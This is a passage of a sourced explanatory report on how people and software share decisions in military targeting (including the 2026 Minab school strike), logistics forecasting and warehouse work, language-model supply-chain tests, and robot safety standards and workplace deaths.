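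The governments didn't decide whether the rules will be legally binding. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that they couldn't agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement.

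Many other governments want binding rules. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that backed them during the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). In *Autonomous weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross also urged states to act now to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. But the convention's members decide by consensus, so a few of them can block what most of the others support, and a few could also block the experts' text in two years.

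### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The case concerns Maven, a targeting system rather than an autonomous drone. The software, made by the American company Palantir, helps staff combine intelligence and select targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help.

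O'Connor puts the school's death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and nobody has established a final count. An Associated Press investigation found that at least one US missile hit the school, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound caused the damage. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. The US government rejected the report and has not directly accepted responsibility.

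The causes are less certain. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. US lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had not released them by 26 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed an intelligence review tied to the strike.

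Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's language model Claude at the time. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, The Next Web reported. Without the Pentagon's findings, the public can't tell whether the error began with the software, an old database entry or a person who misread good information.

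If the UN mission is right about the point of impact, the weapon's final approach worked and the failure lay in the choice of target. More precise guidance would only have made the missile hit the school more reliably. Terminal guidance can't correct a wrong choice of target either. In Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, a Ukrainian drone developer says the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

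The speed of the campaign suggests that someone may have rushed this decision, but doesn't prove it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. But if 50 teams had shared the work equally, each would have had 72 minutes per target, and staff may have prepared many targets long before the war. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review targets, and that this makes mistakes inevitable.

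Speed also multiplies errors already in the data. If 1% of the entries on a target list are out of date, 100 strikes will include about one outdated target, and 1,000 strikes about ten. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which copies current military tasks can speed up this type of error.

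As with the school bus in Austin, a second opinion would help little if both people relied on the same old record. A fresh image would be a better check. Planners could add a constraint that makes the software withhold any target whose last confirmed observation is too old. Lewis said that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. He also wants them to assess the effects of each operation afterwards, because otherwise they can't tell whether their tools make things better or worse.

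In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) studied early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after the AI was introduced, but that alone doesn't show that the AI caused the increase. People also make deadly mistakes without AI. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigations blamed human error.

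Feldstein also told O'Connor that these systems are mainly used to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. US and Israeli forces struck 13,000 targets within a month. By July, the American commander had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the war was still going on in November. Software can produce a longer list, but commanders and politicians have to judge whether striking more targets would bring them closer to their military aim.

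## Logistics

Delivery companies also tend to judge their software by volume, such as parcels sent per hour, and somebody has to notice when volume has become the wrong measure. On most days the software can forecast demand, place stock, assign warehouse tasks and plan routes without human intervention. When people do step in, they usually change a number that the company records, so researchers can check whether the change helped, and often it did not.

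### A working day

Picture a distributor that sends saline, gloves and dressings to hospitals, pharmacies and clinics in one region.

| Time | What the software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Forecasts demand for each product from past sales | Whether they know something that the sales records don't show |
| 03:00 | Works out how much stock each depot should hold | How bad it is to run out, compared with holding too much |
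| 06:00 | Assigns picking and packing tasks | How fast people should work |
| 08:00 | Loads the vans and puts the stops in order | Which deliveries have fixed times and how much lateness matters |
| Until 18:00 | Re-plans after breakdowns and traffic jams | Whether the day's priorities have changed |

The stock calculation looks technical, but it depends on a choice of objective. A standard formula gives the chance that the depot should have of meeting all of a day's demand:

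> chance of having enough = cost of running short / (cost of running short + cost of a leftover), both per unit

Suppose a depot forecasts demand of 500 units, and demand varies around that forecast with a standard deviation of 60. If each unit short costs €4 and each unit left over costs €1, the depot should stock about 550 units, which gives it an 80% chance of meeting demand. If hospitals can't do without the product, each unit short might cost €99. The depot should then stock about 640 units, for a 99% chance of meeting demand, although the forecast hasn't changed.

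At 11:00 a van breaks down, and the software re-plans as usual, sharing the van's 40 remaining stops among the others. At 14:00 a hospital phones to say that another supplier has let it down and it will run out of saline tonight. This time a dispatcher has to change the weights. Constant re-planning makes extra work for drivers who loaded their parcels in route order, because they have to search for them when the order changes. A planner may therefore want to fix the next few stops and let the software rearrange only the later ones.

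### Changing the objective in a shortage

The distributor has 100 cases of saline left. A hospital has ordered 80, and a chain of beauty clinics has ordered 60 at a higher price. The profit is €5 a case from the hospital and €8 from the clinics.

| Objective | Hospital | Clinics | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | 40 | 60 | €680 |
| Hospital first | 80 | 20 | €560 |
| Highest profit, with at least half of each order filled | 40 | 60 | €680 |
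| Hospital first, with at least half of each order filled | 70 | 30 | €590 |

Putting the hospital first costs €120. A planner could instead add a penalty for each case the hospital orders but does not receive. A penalty of €2.90 would change nothing, while one of €3.10 would give the hospital its full order, because the software compares the same two profits for every case. Guaranteeing every customer half of its order would not help the hospital if the software still allocated the rest by profit.

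Customers who expect rationing also order more than they need. The planner should therefore ask the hospital how many days its stock will last, as well as how many cases it wants.

The way software measures delay can affect which customers wait. With one van missing, the distributor could deliver to three customers on time and a fourth two hours late, or to all four 40 minutes late. Software that minimises total delay will choose the first plan (120 minutes rather than 160), while software that minimises the longest delay will choose the second. Either may be reasonable on a single day. But if the fourth customer is a village at the end of a valley, the first rule could make the same people wait every time. Software that plans each day separately won't correct for this unless someone limits each customer's delays over the whole month.

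Planners may also accept a higher cost for resilience. If a second supplier costs an extra €30,000 a year and the main one has a 5% chance each year of a long failure, the second pays for itself on average when a failure would cost more than €600,000. A factory fire could cause such a failure, as could a war that forces ships onto a longer route. Software that minimises the expected cost of a normal year will drop the second supplier, because it only adds expense in the 19 years out of 20 without a failure.

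### When people adjust a forecast

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Three made medicines, food and household products, and the fourth was a retailer. At each company, software produced a forecast from past sales, then staff from departments such as marketing and production met to review it and could change it. Researchers can evaluate these changes without an experiment by comparing both the software's forecast and the staff's with actual sales.

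The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, while the retailer changed 8% of them in one product group and 14% in another. An earlier version of the study, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the average percentage errors:

| Change | Number | Software's error | Error after the change | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 34% |
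| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 28% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 51% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 21% |

Fildes and Goodwin report in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007) that the manufacturers' changes to the software's forecasts reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. That small gain combines a 20-point improvement when staff lowered a forecast with a 10-point loss when they raised one. Fildes and Goodwin blame the loss on optimism, encouraged by colleagues in sales and marketing. More than a third of the increases were in the wrong direction, because sales were lower than even the software's original forecast.

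The average probably exaggerates the harm from raising forecasts. A forecast that is too low can be wrong by at most 100% of sales, but one that is too high can be wrong by any amount, so a few very large increases can dominate the average. When the manufacturers raised a forecast, the median error fell from 20.2% to 17.6%. Optimism still did harm, but a typical increase was harmless or slightly useful.

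Large changes did better than small ones. When the manufacturers raised a forecast by more than the median amount, they got the direction right 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. Someone who makes a large change has to defend it to colleagues and so probably has a good reason, such as a promotion that isn't in the software's data. Many small changes seem to have been reactions to random movements in the sales graph.

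The retailer's increases doubled the average error because its forecasters were often estimating how much stock the shops needed so that they would rarely run out, not how much they would sell. They might raise a forecast of 500 to 550, which is the same step as in the distributor's stock calculation. The error figures are therefore an unfair measure of their forecasting, but the practice was still risky. Another manager could read 550 as expected sales and add 50 more for safety. With the distributor's figures, 600 units would be enough on about 95% of days, a level that nobody had chosen. Fildes and Goodwin found that the retailer had never worked out what risk of running out it wanted to accept.

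### Merchants and packers

Overrides of stock decisions are harder to judge because nobody sees what would have happened if the software's choice had stood. Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* addresses this problem with an experiment run by a retailer of replacement car parts, whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

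The merchants raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining products. This is probably because a new part has little sales history, so a merchant who knows which cars are reaching repair age can add useful information, whereas the software can learn most of what matters about an old part from years of sales data. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* describes a similar pattern at another large retailer. Managers there improved forecasts when data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but made them worse when they gave in to pressure from colleagues or followed badly designed incentives.

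Van Mieghem, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription*, studied packers at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. Software specified which box to use and how to arrange the items, but the packers departed from its instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by using a larger box. Sometimes the packer had better information. For example, a packer can feel that a coat won't squash as flat as the software's plan requires. In other cases the arrangement was too fiddly to follow.

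The researchers trained a model to predict which packages workers would move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance. The experiment ran for two weeks in 2018 and covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages, with orders randomly assigned to the old or new software. Among the packages the model identified, the share that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing time fell by 4.5%, according to the published results. Most packages weren't in this group, so the saving across the whole warehouse was smaller. If the new instructions specify a larger box from the start, the company saves time but doesn't use less cardboard.

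The experiment suggests treating frequent overrides as evidence about the software. If its packing plans are impractical, banning larger boxes or providing more training would not help much.

Banning overrides completely also carries risks. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, describe a textbook that automatic pricing pushed to $23 million, and thousands of products that software priced at a penny, costing some small sellers up to £100,000. A person with no special knowledge could have spotted either mistake. Upper and lower price limits would also have caught both, without anyone having to check.

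### What drivers know

Delivery drivers often ignore the order of stops that software gives them. In 2021, Amazon and MIT ran a competition to learn from drivers' choices. They released data on 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers drove in five American metropolitan areas in 2018, and asked researchers to write software to predict the order in which good drivers visit their stops.

Experienced drivers know where they can park, which roads are awkward at certain hours and which customers they can serve from one parking space. A route that minimises distance leaves all of this out. For example, one route might be 42 kilometres long and require five searches for parking, while another is 45 kilometres long and requires two. At 30 kilometres an hour, the extra distance takes six minutes. If each search also takes six minutes, a driver on the longer route finishes 12 minutes earlier.

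The winners, William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun, noticed that drivers tend to finish one small zone before starting the next. They took a conventional program that searches for short routes and added penalties for breaking such patterns. This made the drivers' knowledge part of the formula the program minimizes, so the program could apply it on streets a new driver wouldn't know.

Copying drivers can also preserve their bad habits. The organisers dealt with this by grading the routes and scoring entries against the good ones, but someone had to choose what counted as good. Old routes can't show that a road closed this morning or that a customer has broken a leg and needs longer to reach the door. So drivers still need a way to depart from the plan and, ideally, to explain why.

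### Language models in the Beer Game

Researchers have begun to test whether language models can run a supply chain with no people in it. Their usual test is the Beer Game, a classroom simulation from the 1960s. Each week, a retailer, a wholesaler and a distributor decide how much beer to order from the next company up the chain, and a factory decides how much to brew. Deliveries take about two weeks, the players can't talk, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. All the players try to keep down the combined cost of holding stock and failing to fill orders. A small rise in customer demand typically grows into wild swings in orders by the time it reaches the factory, a pattern known as the *bullwhip effect*.

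*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared language models in all four roles with more than 100 students. Without special preparation, GPT-5 mini cut costs by 33% relative to the students, and Qwen-3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, cut them by 77%. With better instructions, shared data and spending limits, the best set-up cut costs by 80%.

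The averages conceal large differences between runs, even though customers bought the same amounts each time:

| Model | Average cost over 30 runs | Most expensive run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B after extra training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

Small differences between the models' orders grew from week to week and from the retailer up to the factory, even when customers bought exactly four units every week. Long and colleagues had each model answer 10 or 100 times and took the most common order, but the results were no steadier. The models overreacted to unfilled orders and didn't account for beer already on its way, so asking again mostly produced the same mistake.

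A fixed budget worked better. It stopped a model that had run out of stock from placing a huge order, and cut costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The software enforced the budget instead of relying on the model to follow an instruction to spend carefully. Dai and colleagues stress this difference, arguing that prompts can't reliably keep a system within hard limits. In the Beer Game, two of the models Long and colleagues tried broke basic ordering rules in more than a quarter of cases.

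The wording of the instruction mattered most for weaker models. Replacing "minimize total costs" with an instruction that named the costs of unfilled orders and of stock reduced GPT-4o mini's costs by 44% but made almost no difference to stronger models. Telling every model what customers were buying that week helped, but the stronger models did worse with five weeks of history and analysis added than with the current figure alone.

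The extra training in the table rewarded one shared model based on the costs of all four roles. When Long and colleagues trained a separate model for each role on its own costs, orders became only a little steadier and extreme orders remained. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) likewise found that self-interested models made the whole chain perform worse, and that sharing information helped. In a real supply chain, the four roles usually belong to different companies, so people would have to agree to share their figures and decide who pays when one company accepts higher costs to benefit the rest.

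These models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026, which may order more steadily. A company would also want to compare them with ordinary stock-control software, which always gives the same answer for the same figures. The game has one product and one fixed objective, so it tests routine ordering well, but not whether a model would recognise that a hospital's phone call should change the objective.

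### The pace of warehouse work

A warehouse worker who walks between shelves might spend 20 seconds walking to each item and 10 seconds picking it up, which comes to 120 items an hour, or 1,200 in a ten-hour shift. If the company buys robots that bring the shelves to the worker, and this cuts the 20 seconds to five, the worker picks 240 items an hour, or 2,400 a shift. The robots are working as designed and the worker's hands move no faster, but the worker's back and shoulders make twice as many movements, with less time between them.

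If the company's objective counts items per hour but not injuries, the software will score faster work as an improvement even if more workers are hurt. A target based on the new speed then leaves workers to choose between slowing down and facing discipline, or keeping up and risking injury.

In December 2024, the Democratic-led majority staff of the US Senate's labour committee published *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"*, an investigation of Amazon's warehouses. The staff interviewed 135 workers and examined company documents. They concluded that the warehouses recorded over 30% more injuries than the industry average in 2023, and that Amazon had rejected safety measures proposed by its own researchers.

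One internal study, Project Soteria, began in 2020. It examined two temporary policies from the pandemic, under which workers got more time off and Amazon stopped disciplining those who missed speed targets. Both lowered the risk of injury, according to ABC News' *Senate report alleges Amazon rejected warehouse safety recommendations due to productivity concerns*, and the team asked to make them permanent. Managers refused because of the possible effect on productivity. The Senate staff say that managers then gave the team a new assignment:

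> Before: reduce injuries
>
> After: maximise productivity, subject to injuries not increasing

In the second version, injuries changed from part of the objective to a constraint set at the existing level. A change that prevented 100 injuries but slowed the warehouse slightly would therefore count as a failure.

The Washington Post's *Senate probe finds Amazon manipulated workplace injury data* describes a 2021 study, Project Elderwand, which estimated that a picker could make 1,940 repetitive movements in a ten-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds, before the risk of a lower-back injury rose. At one movement per item, the worker in the example would reach the limit after about eight hours. Task-assignment software could then switch the worker to a different job for the last two hours, which would reduce that worker's picks by 19%. The Senate staff say Amazon never adopted the limit and gave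 "customer experience" as the reason.

Amazon rejected the report. It said that its own economists had found Soteria's methods flawed, and that the forced breaks Elderwand tested had proved ineffective. It also said that between 2019 and 2023 its rate of recordable injuries in the United States fell by 28%, and its rate of injuries causing lost time by 75%, while deliveries got faster. Amazon attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers, not to pushing people harder. In Washington state, a judge who heard six weeks of testimony threw out citations against the company and ruled that the state hadn't shown that Amazon's pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the ruling survived an appeal.

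The ruling is the strongest part of Amazon's reply, because the judge heard experts from both sides, whereas the Senate staff relied heavily on workers who came forward. The falling injury rate is weaker evidence about pace, because better equipment could have reduced injuries while fast work still caused some of those that remained. For example, Amazon's software now directs workers to shelves between mid-thigh and shoulder height, which the company says cut the cumulative force on the lower back by an average of 5%. The failure of forced breaks does not show that 1,940 is the wrong limit, because workers may have made up the lost time afterwards and so made just as many movements.

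Amazon also says that it bases its targets on what most workers at a site already achieve. Their output shows that people can keep up the pace for a week, but not that they can do so for years without injury, and it excludes workers who have left because of pain.

In 2026, union members at a New York warehouse obtained a state investigation of safety there, according to *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable*, published by Open Society Foundations, which funds advocacy. In September, four former warehouse workers brought a proposed class action accusing Amazon of discriminating against pregnant employees (Williams, 2026, *Pregnant Amazon workers sue, accusing retailer of systematic discrimination*). The Senate staff had listed the treatment of pregnant workers as a subject for further investigation. A bill that Senator Markey's office (2024) promoted after the report would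 make safe pace a constraint by banning dangerous speed quotas, and would require companies to disclose the quotas they use.

### Rules for overrides

People improved forecasts and stock decisions mainly when they knew something the software didn't, so a company can require them to record that information on a form. They could write that the hospital's other supplier has failed, for example, but not just that the number looks low. The form should also have them state whether they are correcting a fact or changing a priority. From the answers, the British retailer would have learned that its forecasters were really setting stock levels.

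The company needs to record the software's forecast, the person's revised forecast, the reason for the change and the result. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin, 69% of companies claimed to record their reasons, but none of the four companies they observed did it effectively. With good records, a company might find that changes made for promotions reduce the error by eight points while changes made on instinct increase it by five. It could keep allowing changes for promotions and require a second person to approve those made on instinct.

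When staff change a stock order, the company can't tell from its records alone what the software's choice would have achieved. It could let the software's choice stand in a small random share of low-stakes cases and compare the results, but it shouldn't do this with a hospital's saline. It could also stop staff from making very small changes to forecasts, because these changes take time and rarely help.

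Companies should evaluate safety overrides separately. A picker who slows down because of back pain, or a driver who skips an icy lane, lowers the day's output, so a system that scores overrides by profit or speed would count either decision as a mistake. The company should let the person at risk decide without penalty, and judge this policy by injuries over months. If many pickers slow down at the same station, managers should lower its target or redesign the station.

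## Robotic assembly

In an assembly cell, robots and people put products together within a few square metres, and a bad decision can lead a robot to crush someone in under a second. The harm is faster than in a warehouse, where a target that is too high wears workers down over months. It therefore matters who may change the cell's goals and who may change the minimum distance between a moving robot and a person.

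### From the design to a finished pump

Take a cell that builds small water pumps. Its engineers have designed the housing so that the bearing must go in before the cover, which fixes part of the task sequence before anyone buys a robot. Software can then divide the work, using estimates of how long each task takes:

| Task | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Press in the bearing | 12 s | 8 s |
| Route the cable | 10 s | 30 s |
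| Drive six screws | 18 s | 12 s |
| Inspect the seal | 8 s | 2 s |

The person and the robot can work on different pumps at the same time, so output depends on whichever takes longer per pump. In the fastest division of work, the person handles the cable and the inspection (18 seconds) and the robot handles the bearing and screws (20 seconds), which produces 180 pumps an hour. The robot's camera inspects a seal four times as fast as a person does, but adding inspection to the robot's work would slow production because the robot already takes longer per pump.

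If the manager puts quality before speed, the robot should do the inspection as well. It then needs 22 seconds per pump, and output falls to 164 an hour. Suppose 1% of seals are faulty, a tired person misses one fault in five and the camera misses one in 50. At a profit of €5 a pump, the change costs €82 an hour and prevents about one faulty pump from leaving the factory every three hours. It pays if each faulty pump that reaches a customer costs more than about €250. A faulty pump may cost less than that if it runs a garden fountain, but far more if it cools hospital equipment.

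*Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* examines the fastening of collars on aircraft fuselages. Some collars are harder to reach than others, so people and robots could usefully share the job. The paper compares a fenced robot with two open layouts, one with sensors in fixed positions and one in which the safety zone moves with the robot.

Once the tasks are allocated, motion-planning software finds a path for the arm around the fixtures. Following this path exactly works well until the arm makes contact with something. If the arm acts like a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per millimetre and the bearing is half a millimetre off centre, the arm pushes on the housing with 50 newtons, about the weight of five kilograms. *Force control* lets the arm yield when it meets resistance. At a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre, the same error produces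 a push of only 1 newton, and the robot can move the bearing in small circles until it slips into the hole. The robot then presses the bearing fully into place and checks that the force rises at the right depth.

### Changing a goal and changing a safety limit

Force control can handle small variations between parts, but a change of supplier is harder because all the new bearings might need 20% more force. The robot can measure the extra force but can't determine whether the cause is a snug fit or a cracked housing. An engineer has to cut open or test some finished pumps, then raise the force limit or reject the batch. The camera may also need new reference images, since a seal of a different colour could look like a defect.

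If pumps start to leak at 10:00 and somebody notices at 11:30, the 270 made in between are suspect. Software may trace the leak to one batch of seals, but a manager has to decide whether to hold back all 270, stop the line or carry on with slower and closer inspection.

These decisions concern the product. A change that affects how the robot could hurt someone needs a different authority:

| Change | Who should approve it | New risk assessment? |
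|---|---|---|
| Put quality before speed, using programs already assessed | Shift supervisor | No |
| Press bearings in harder | Process engineer | Yes, if a hand could get between the parts |
| Use a heavier or sharper part | Process engineer and safety specialist | Yes |
| Let the robot move faster near people | Safety specialist | Yes |

A supervisor who is behind on the day's target has a strong reason to want a faster robot, but shouldn't be able to get one by changing a safety setting. The safest arrangement keeps production targets and safety limits in separate systems. Then, even if the planner is set to 2 metres per second, a safety controller that the planner can't alter limits the arm to 1.

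### The 2025 edition of ISO 10218

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) covers the robot as its manufacturer supplies it. *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the robot once a company has installed it with its tools, parts and surrounding machinery.

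The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot". Only an *application* can be collaborative, and an application includes the workpieces and the task program as well as the robot. ISO points out that a hot metal bolt can cause harm despite being small, while a large box of paper tissues is harmless. A factory therefore can't make a job safe just by buying an arm sold as collaborative, or assume that last year's risk assessment still holds after a change of supplier.

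According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the 2011 edition only implied that the assessment included the parts, the intended use and the safeguards. The 2025 edition makes this explicit and adds cybersecurity requirements. It also absorbs most of ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that work near people.

Part 1 lists three capabilities that a robot can have for collaborative work:

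- With *hand-guided control*, a worker leads the arm by hand.
- With *power and force limiting*, the robot may touch a person, but limits on force and pressure keep the contact from causing injury.
- With *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot slows or stops so that it never reaches a person while moving.

### How far away a person must be

Speed and separation monitoring relies on a *protective separation distance*, the smallest gap that still gives the robot time to stop. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the formula from ISO/TS 15066:

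> S = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

- Sₕ is how far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops.
- Sᵣ is how far the robot moves before it starts to brake.
- Sₛ is how far the robot moves while braking.
- C is how far a hand or other body part can enter the sensing field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d is the uncertainty in the person's measured position.
- Z_r is the uncertainty in the robot's position.

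Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the constant speed the specification uses. The robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, and then travels 0.15 metres in the 0.3 seconds it takes to stop. The last three terms add up to 0.2 metres.

> Person: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m
>
> Robot before braking: 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m
>
> Robot while braking: 0.15 m
>
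> Allowances: 0.20 m
>
> Total: 1.09 m

The person's movement accounts for more than half of the distance. Someone running at 3 metres per second would need 1.65 metres, so the result depends on the assumption that people walk.

A faster robot needs more space. If it brakes equally hard at every speed, doubling its speed doubles its stopping time and quadruples its stopping distance:

| Robot speed | Time to stop, after reacting | Protective distance |
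|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.69 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.3 s | 1.09 m |
| 1.5 m/s | 0.45 s | 1.57 m |
| 2 m/s | 0.6 s | 2.12 m |

Running a robot faster may not increase its output. For example, a robot working alone beside a walkway might take 20 seconds per part at 1 metre per second and 15 seconds at 2 metres per second. At the slower speed it stops only when someone comes within 1.09 metres. If nobody does, it makes 180 parts an hour. At the faster speed it could make 240, but it stops whenever someone passes within 2.12 metres. If those stops total 15 minutes an hour, output falls to 180, and any further stops make the faster setting less productive than the slower one.

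A heavier part can have a similar effect. If a new supplier's housing increases the robot's stopping time to 0.4 seconds and its stopping distance to 0.2 metres, the protective distance at 1 metre per second rises from 1.09 to 1.30 metres. A buyer who chose that housing to save money would make the old safety setting wrong, even though the robot itself had not changed.

Companies typically set a robot to one constant speed, slow enough for the most dangerous situation possible at its workstation, according to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*. This lengthens every cycle, including those when nobody is near. ISO/TS 15066 also lets the robot recalculate the distance it must keep from people as they move, and speed up when they leave. In an experiment by Scalera and colleagues, summarised by Himmelsbach and colleagues, a sorting job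 shared by a person and a robot took 10% less time when the safety zones changed size with the speeds of both.

Another way to avoid stops is to warn the worker. In a system by Grushko and colleagues (also summarised by Himmelsbach and colleagues), three cameras tracked the worker's hands, and the worker's gloves vibrated when a hand was in the robot's planned path. Participants finished their task more efficiently with the warnings than without them. Having the worker do part of the re-planning seems reasonable for saving time, but not as the only protection, because a person may miss a vibration or react too slowly.

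Himmelsbach and colleagues propose that the robot keep a smaller distance from automated carts than from people, since hitting a cart costs only money. Their thermal cameras could detect a person up to four metres away, but clothing and helmets hide body heat. Mistaking a person for a cart could kill someone, whereas the opposite mistake wastes only a few seconds. The robot should therefore use the smaller distance only after it has positively identified the cart, for example from a radio signal, and checked that nobody is beside it.

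### Faults that bring people into the cell

The person who responds to a sensor fault often has to walk in among the machines. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) found 41 deaths in official records. In 32 of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim directly. At least 24 happened during maintenance. The records describe the type of maintenance in 17 of those cases, and in 12 of the 17 the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault.

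Layne searched written descriptions for words such as "robot", so the count may miss some deaths. Maintenance appeared in 42% of the earlier cases and 73% of the later ones. However, the descriptions also became longer from 2011, so better records could explain much of the rise.

Regina Elsea, aged 20, operated machinery at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Alabama. On 18 June 2016 she entered a cell to deal with a sensor fault. A machine started up and a robotic arm struck her, fatally injuring her, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*.

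US law requires employers to use a procedure called *lockout/tagout* before this kind of work. Workers switch off the energy supply and each put a personal padlock on the switch, so nobody can restart the machine until every lock is removed. Ajin had such a procedure, but in the 15 minutes before the accident, workers entered cells without following it at least five times in front of their supervisors, and supervisors did the same twice.

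The company pleaded guilty and paid $1.5 million in fines and restitution. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, had also cited it for 51 violations, 48 of them wilful, and the company later agreed to pay more than $1.3 million in penalties.

Punishing the company doesn't remove the reason to skip the lockout. If locking out takes three minutes and a sensor fails ten times a shift, following the rule stops production for half an hour each shift. Managers who measure only output will be tempted to ignore skipped lockouts. Engineers could reduce the temptation by fixing the sensor, or by moving it to where someone can clean it from outside the cell.

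In a more recent case in South Korea, a worker died after people restarted a robot because they thought its cell was empty. According to 설 (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* ("Robot restarted with worker still inside"), staff were testing a machine that stacks goods on pallets on 21 September 2026 when it developed a problem. They stopped the machine, dealt with the problem and told everyone to leave. A contractor in his forties was still inside, tidying products on a pallet, when the machine restarted and crushed his upper body. He died four days later, and the authorities are investigating.

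A personal padlock would probably have protected him, because it works even when nobody knows where a worker is, but it can't protect someone who needs the robot to move. *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm*, from The Machine Record, describes a 2018 case in which a 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor and asked the operator to restart the robots to check the repair. The first two cycles went well, but during the third, the worker stepped into one robot's area and the arm came down.

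For tests like this, a worker can carry an *enabling device*, a three-position switch that lets the robot move only while someone holds it in the middle position. The robot stops if a frightened worker lets go or squeezes harder. If the test has to run at full speed, everyone should watch from outside.

Deaths are rare, so injury claims give a broader picture. *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,076 claims. About 85% involved a week or less off work, and 87% involved robots fixed in place. At least 202 involved a robot without power, so switching a robot off doesn't prevent every injury. A worker can still strain their back lifting a robot part or fall while reaching it.

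Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years. Suresh and colleagues suggest that new safety standards helped, which is plausible, but the claims don't record how many hours people spent near robots. The study codes 76% of claims as collaborative, but this doesn't show that collaborative work is especially dangerous. The category included jobs such as welding and material handling, which a factory may also do with the robot behind a fence.

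*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) analyses severe injuries reported to OSHA. The 54 accidents with stationary robots mainly caused finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. The paper recommends systems that detect individual limbs and fingers. A sensor that recognises only a whole body could miss a hand reaching in.

### When an immediate stop is dangerous

An arm that stops against a person can keep them trapped. Its brakes lock the joints to keep it from falling, so it may continue to press on the person after the motors switch off. ISHN reports that in the Ajin accident, the arm pinned Elsea against another machine and her co-workers had to free her. In the case that the CDC, the US public health agency, documented in 1984, the danger was the gap between the back of the robot and a fixed pole. Moving the pole would have removed that danger, whereas an emergency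 button would have left the gap in place.

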